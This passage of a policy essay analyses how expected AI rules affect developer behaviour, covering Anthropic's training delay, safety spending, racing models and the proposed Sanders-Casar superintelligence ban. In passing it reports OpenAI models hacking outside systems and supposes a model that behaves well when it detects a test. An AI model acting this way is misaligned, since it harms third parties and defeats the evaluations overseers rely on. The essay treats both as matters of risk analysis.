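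Critics doubt that Anthropic's 14-day wait will achieve much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues during the wait. The wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it as AI research became automated. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the measures to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

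These estimates measure how much time the delay gains for the world, not whether it achieves Anthropic's stated aim of making its next model safer or harder to steal. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's staff may be able to find out, because they can see more of what the company does with the time.

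Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. That added about $130bn to the company's value, far more than it could plausibly gain or lose from a six-week delay. The shares had listed less than two weeks earlier and had already risen about 10% from the previous week's low, so the increase is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay itself.

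Conviction therefore explains the delay best, though OpenAI's troubles had made delaying less of a sacrifice. The prospect of legislation explains the publicity better than it explains the delay, since Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in law.

### What developers spend, and on what

Promises would be easier to judge if developers published what they spend on safety. No frontier developer is known to do so regularly, and the figure would be hard to define. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but it also makes it a better product, so the company would have paid for that training anyway.

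The best recent figure comes from *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), which reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety-related work. At an illustrative $2m per employee per year, the total is $200m. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but more than a hundred times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance for a very large model. Preparing compliance paperwork alone would not require moving so many people.

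Developers' promises of computing power for safety work deserve some suspicion. In July 2023, while American and European politicians were debating how to regulate AI, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team broke up in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%. The threat of regulation may have encouraged OpenAI to make the promise, but it did not ensure that the team got the computing power.

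A randomized survey suggests a similar gap between concern and spending. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail. Some read about a proposed general law on AI, and others read about rules from their industry's regulator, existing law or a new privacy law. A control group read nothing about regulation. All then said how they would use AI and divide a budget for it.

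Reading about any version of the regulation made managers in the survey rate safety and accidents as more important. Those who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes and gave 3 percentage points more of the budget to developing an AI strategy. They took that money mainly from employee training and AI software purchases. The survey did not show that they would spend more on making AI safe, since an AI strategy could just as easily be a plan for handling legal risk.

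The random assignment is a great strength, since differences between the groups must come from what they read or from chance. But the managers reported intentions, not actual spending, and they worked for companies that use AI rather than develop it. The drop in planned AI use was clearest among firms with less than $10m in revenue, which have little in common with OpenAI. The results are more relevant to a developer's customers, who might buy less AI while a law is pending.

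Expected and new laws have most clearly led companies to produce documents, such as OpenAI's training-data summaries and Anthropic's framework for SB 53. These can help regulators and the public catch a company that breaks its commitments, but they do not by themselves make a model less likely to attack someone's computers. Reducing that risk takes better training, monitoring and security, and managers who are willing to stop a project.

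Before its models began hacking outside systems in 2026, OpenAI had published a safety framework, signed the EU code and become subject to SB 53. Yet Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach then forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed such slowdowns but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

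## Does racing to act before the rules increase risk?

An expected rule increases risk if developers skip safety work to act before it applies, and if the resulting harm outweighs the benefit of any extra care the rule encourages. Those who fear such a race expect a company to cut its testing to release a model before a cut-off date, then take steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights. They expect that by the time the rule applies, so many people will depend on the model that the government will soften the rule or not enforce it.

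### From less testing to a weaker law

How much safety a company loses by testing less depends on how quickly testing finds faults. Suppose each month of testing finds 30% of the serious faults that remain. Out of 100 faults, the company finds 30 in the first month, 21 in the second and 15 in the third. If it skips the third month to meet a date, it releases the model with 49 faults instead of 34, and if it skips all three, it releases the model with all 100. In the release example, only companies facing a close decision would rush because of the rule.

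One reply is that early release makes AI safer, because users find faults that testers miss, and it is better to find them in today's models than in stronger ones. OpenAI has long defended gradual release on these grounds. Researchers at Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5 within days of its release, which gives the argument some support.

Releasing weaker models earlier may help companies find faults, but a cut-off date leads a company to release the same model with less testing. Early release also helps only if the faults show up in ordinary use and the company can still repair the model. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may also show no faults to its first million users. A company can get much of the benefit by giving the model to a few hundred outside testers before release.

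A company can undo a hasty release only if it has kept the model's weights private, and even then thieves may have copied them or rivals may have trained on the model's answers. Rushing out a closed model is still much less dangerous than rushing out one whose weights anyone can download.

The claim that users will protect a risky model from the law is the weakest part of the argument. The cases of Uber and TikTok suggest that popular products get delays more often than lasting exemptions, and releasing a model a few weeks early does little to make it more popular.

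### Competition already sets much of the pace

Developers have strong reasons to hurry even without an expected rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a dangerous period that begins when AI automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

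Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Labs in a race slow down by a month only if a month's delay across the industry would lower *H* by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ the advantage that a month's head start gives in the contest. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be only *r*, because no lab could gain on the others and each would take the whole danger into account.

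In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. If only one lab slows to the common pace, the others cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

Gan does not include an expected rule in this model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the rule arrives at a rate of 0.8 a year, or 6.7% a month, and exempts AI models that already exist. If the exemption is worth a share *m* of a lab's value, the hurdle rises by 3 × 6.7% × *m*. For a company worth $1.5tn, the $1.8bn saving in the release example is 0.12% of its value, so the hurdle rises by about 0.02 percentage points. To matter as much as the contest, the exemption would have to be worth more than a third of the company.

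This supports the view that competition sets the pace, but the strength of the contest is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at that speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle at the same speed is only 1.7%. An expected rule would then matter relatively more, though the $1.8bn saving would still be tiny compared with the contest.

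Slowing down doesn't automatically reduce risk either. In the model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), delay would make catastrophe more likely if safety research produced nothing, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems. The central unknown is how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much danger it removes. The benefit of the three months of testing is uncertain too, because testing protects people only if the company finds faults and fixes them.

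### When a cut-off date shortens testing

Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an older and simpler model of how a race affects that effort.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's enmity *e* is 0 if it does not care who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

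Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A higher μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

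Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if the teams know no one's capability, 50% if each knows only its own and 52% if they know everyone's.

There is no government in this model, and the following extension is not part of the paper. Suppose a rule will cost a successful project a share *k* of its value unless the team finishes before a cut-off date, which it does if its score *c* − *s* is high enough. If lawmakers may drop the rule, *k* is the cost multiplied by the chance that they keep it. Let *q* be the probability that the winner misses the date. With full enmity, the safety level becomes

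s = (μ ÷ n) × (1 − k × q)

A winner can now expect to keep only 1 − *kq* of the project's value, so it has less to lose from a disaster. But a small cut in safety still brings the same benefit as before. It turns some losses into late wins and an equal number of late wins into timely ones, so the net increase is entirely in wins that come before the date and escape the rule.

The table gives the results for two teams with μ = 1.

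| Expected rule | Chance that the winner misses the date | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.50 | 50% |
| Takes half the project's value, exempts early finishers | 10% | 0.475 | 52.5% |
| The same | 40% | 0.40 | 60% |
| The same | 80% | 0.30 | 70% |
| Takes half the value, exempts nobody | Not applicable | 0.50 | 50% |
| Takes 0.07% of the value, exempts early finishers | 80% | 0.4997 | 50.03% |
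| Damages for a disaster, exempts nobody | Not applicable | 0.70 | 30% |

A cut-off date therefore shortens testing when the exemption is valuable and teams could plausibly miss the date. Teams have no reason to hurry if they are sure to meet it or will almost certainly miss it. In this example, once the chance of missing the date passes about 89%, a team does better to give up on it and take more precautions. A rule has almost no effect if complying costs as little as The Future Society estimated, 0.07% of the investment in a very large model.

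The last row is relevant to the reply that a credible threat of law makes companies careful. If a team that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to a share *l* of a successful project's value, its safety level rises to μ/*n* + *l*/(1 + *l*). Damages of a quarter of that value cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%. The threat works because the law covers hasty and careful models alike, so exempting early models would remove the effect for any team that met the exemption's deadline. The threat also works only if the company can afford the damages.

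These percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Unlike the teams in this model, real developers release many AI systems and can respond to one another between releases.

### When rivals slow down without a government

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

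The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the danger of racing ahead from the point where capability and safety are level.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not constant racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.9, both firms would be better off slowing down together. But if the rival always races, a leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. Slowing down would lose it about 1.5%, so it races too. Faster safety research and more patient investors both make restraint easier.

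In the middle range, the two firms can sustain restraint if each threatens to race from then on once the other speeds up. The threat works best if each firm quickly finds out that the other has sped up. When a firm can hide its best models for long enough, it builds a lead before its rival notices, and restraint may fail. Outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could therefore help companies trust one another.

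This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. Frontier developers release models every few months, so it is more realistic to assume that they can respond to each other, although if one broke away near the end of the race, the others might not have time to.

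Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning suggests a danger in announcing a ban in advance, although they do not consider this case. If everyone knows that development will stop on 1 July, a firm that races in June keeps its lead during the ban, and its rival can no longer respond by racing. The threat of that response, which kept both firms careful in May, no longer deters them. The danger is smaller if the ban also removes the lead, for example by making the most capable models illegal to keep.

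### A ban announced before its text

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban of this kind on 3 September 2026, in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet available. The sponsors released the text 20 days later. Until then, developers knew about the proposed ban but not which models it would cover.

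The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

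The bill also covers "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed traits, even for use inside the company. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so the ban would apparently cover models already on sale.

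*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would face long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends. A developer that gave the bill a 2% chance of passing would have no reason to postpone a training run, since waiting made no sense below 12% in the training example. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the bill was announced, but it had been preparing the model for weeks. Developers' behaviour since September shows little about how they would respond to a ban they took seriously.

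If Congress instead passed the bill and gave companies six months' notice, the ban would slow developers down. Releasing a model early would bring no legal protection, because even possessing it would become illegal. Starting a $2bn training run would make little sense if the resulting model was likely to have one of the six traits.

A developer would still have a reason to use its existing models as intensively as possible while they were legal, because it could keep the code and research they produced. The gain from such a sprint would be limited, because in Gan's model research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power behind it. A lab would have to abandon its customers to raise the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 95%. It would then work about 38% faster and gain a little over two months of extra progress in six months, not counting any help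 from better models.

The notice period could also make testing less thorough. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. A company that tested its model for a banned trait and found it would have difficulty claiming ignorance later, so its lawyers might advise against testing. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report what they find. The bill already partly does this, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company keep a modified model.

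Publishing the weights would be the most dangerous response. A company is unlikely to do this deliberately, because it would earn little and could make powerful enemies. But during a six-month wait, an employee who opposed the ban could leak the weights, or a thief could steal them.

Casar has also proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and called it a priority for the next Congress. This bill might cause more of a rush than the broad ban. If it stopped automated research but left existing models legal, a developer could keep whatever it had built before the deadline. The developer would then have a strong incentive to do as much automated research as it could before the deadline, even though the bill aims to prevent that research.

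A domestic ban would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, which the bill directs the government to seek. Fear of foreign rivals could encourage American companies to speed up development before a ban, but a lead gained that way might not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

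### Should the law protect those who acted under the old rule?

Governments can reduce a rush to act before the rules by rewarding companies less for it, but this means withholding protection from people who obeyed the law at the time. Two works in law and economics approach that choice differently.

Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not compensate or exempt people who lose from a change in the law. Companies already bear the risk that demand will fall or a rival will invent something better, which makes them invest carefully. If the government protects them from legal change, they will invest too much in things the law may soon forbid. Investors can limit their losses by holding shares in many companies.

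Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) considers the cost of changing what people have already built. A company that spent heavily to meet the old standard may have to spend much more to reach the new one than a company starting afresh. If the extra safety is worth less than the cost of upgrading, it is better to let the older company keep to the old standard.

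The safeguard that costs $30m to build in during training and $100m to add later illustrates both arguments. If it prevents $60m of harm, every new model should have it. But adding it to an existing model costs $40m more than it is worth, so Shavell's reasoning favours an exemption. Kaplow's reasoning favours refusing one, because a developer that expects an exemption will leave the safeguard out during training, and society will lose the $30m net benefit of building it in then.

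A legislator can reconcile the two by exempting only models whose developers could not reasonably have foreseen the rule. A model from 2022 would then have a much stronger case for exemption than one released a week before a well-known cut-off date. Kaplow's argument also depends on the new rule being an improvement. If a government bans something harmless, companies that held back in anticipation have missed an opportunity for no benefit.

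### Ways to change the rules without causing a rush

The table applies several designs to the release example, in which the rule costs $2bn and the company could skip three months of testing. Unless the date is a surprise, the company knows the rule will start during those three months.

| Design | Saving from releasing early | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption, known date | $1.8bn | Old models escape most of the rule |
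| Permanent exemption, surprise date | $0.33bn | Companies cannot prepare |
| Exemption that expires after six months | $0.09bn | Companies must adapt or retire older models |
| Cut-off at the date of the proposal | None | Companies must act on bills that may fail |
| Duties on continued use | None | Companies must adapt older models at once |

Setting the cut-off at the date of the proposal removes the reward for rushing, because the date has already passed when companies learn of it. Tax authorities often use this method to stop people from rearranging their affairs between a budget speech and the vote. It suits AI bills less well because most bills in Congress fail, whereas British budgets nearly always pass, and a developer could not treat every bill as law. Leaks and early announcements also weaken the method. If the Sanders and Casar bill had exempted models released before its text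 appeared, developers would have had 20 days to rush out releases.

The American constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, so Congress could not imprison someone for having trained a model before a ban. It could punish them for keeping or running the model after the ban took effect.

The right length for a temporary exemption depends on how long developers keep their models in use. In the table, the company keeps the model and pays the $2bn six months later. But if developers replace their models every few months, even a short grace period can exempt a model for as long as it is in use. Such a grace period still does less harm than the decades of protection that old power plants received, because the replacement model has to comply.

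Duties attached to continued use avoid this problem. Under such a rule, a company may sell or run a model after a certain date only if it meets the new standard, regardless of when the company first released it. The EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images works this way. But some companies will have to withdraw useful products or pay for changes that cost more than they are worth, as Shavell feared. Regulators could allow individual exceptions when a company proves that the change is impractical, but then every company has a reason to apply for one.

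Short notice gives developers less time to rush, but also less time to comply, as the sudden suspension of Fable 5 showed. Short notice after a bill passes is also of limited use if the bill has been public for months. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop new construction as soon as it became law, but builders have been able to read it since March. Surprise works best for emergency orders and export controls, which officials can prepare in private.

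A legislature could also make the exemption depend on testing. For example, it could exempt a model released before the cut-off only if an outside evaluator had tested it for three months before release. Companies could not skip those tests and still get the exemption, but they might start them earlier, on a less finished model. The tests would also take up evaluators' time, which may be scarce just before a deadline.

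Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) supports adopting a powerful technology gradually while society learns about its dangers. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new, more productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors may be unable to switch back. It is therefore best to start with a few sectors and expand faster as experience makes a disaster look less likely. When the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can justify slower adoption.

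In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but generally does not fix the problem, because the potential harm varies by sector. For frontier AI, regulators could allow a new AI model in office software well before they allow it in hospitals or power grids. Such limits would make it harder for a developer to gain users who depend on its model in sensitive sectors before a rule applies, and easier for a government to withdraw a model that proved dangerous.

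Gradual adoption also delays the benefits. A hospital that waits two years for a model that improves diagnosis will lose patients it could have saved. Announcing the timetable in advance could cause a smaller rush, as developers compete to enter each sector when it opens. Limits on customers don't affect a model that the developer uses only inside the company, where the most capable models appear first.
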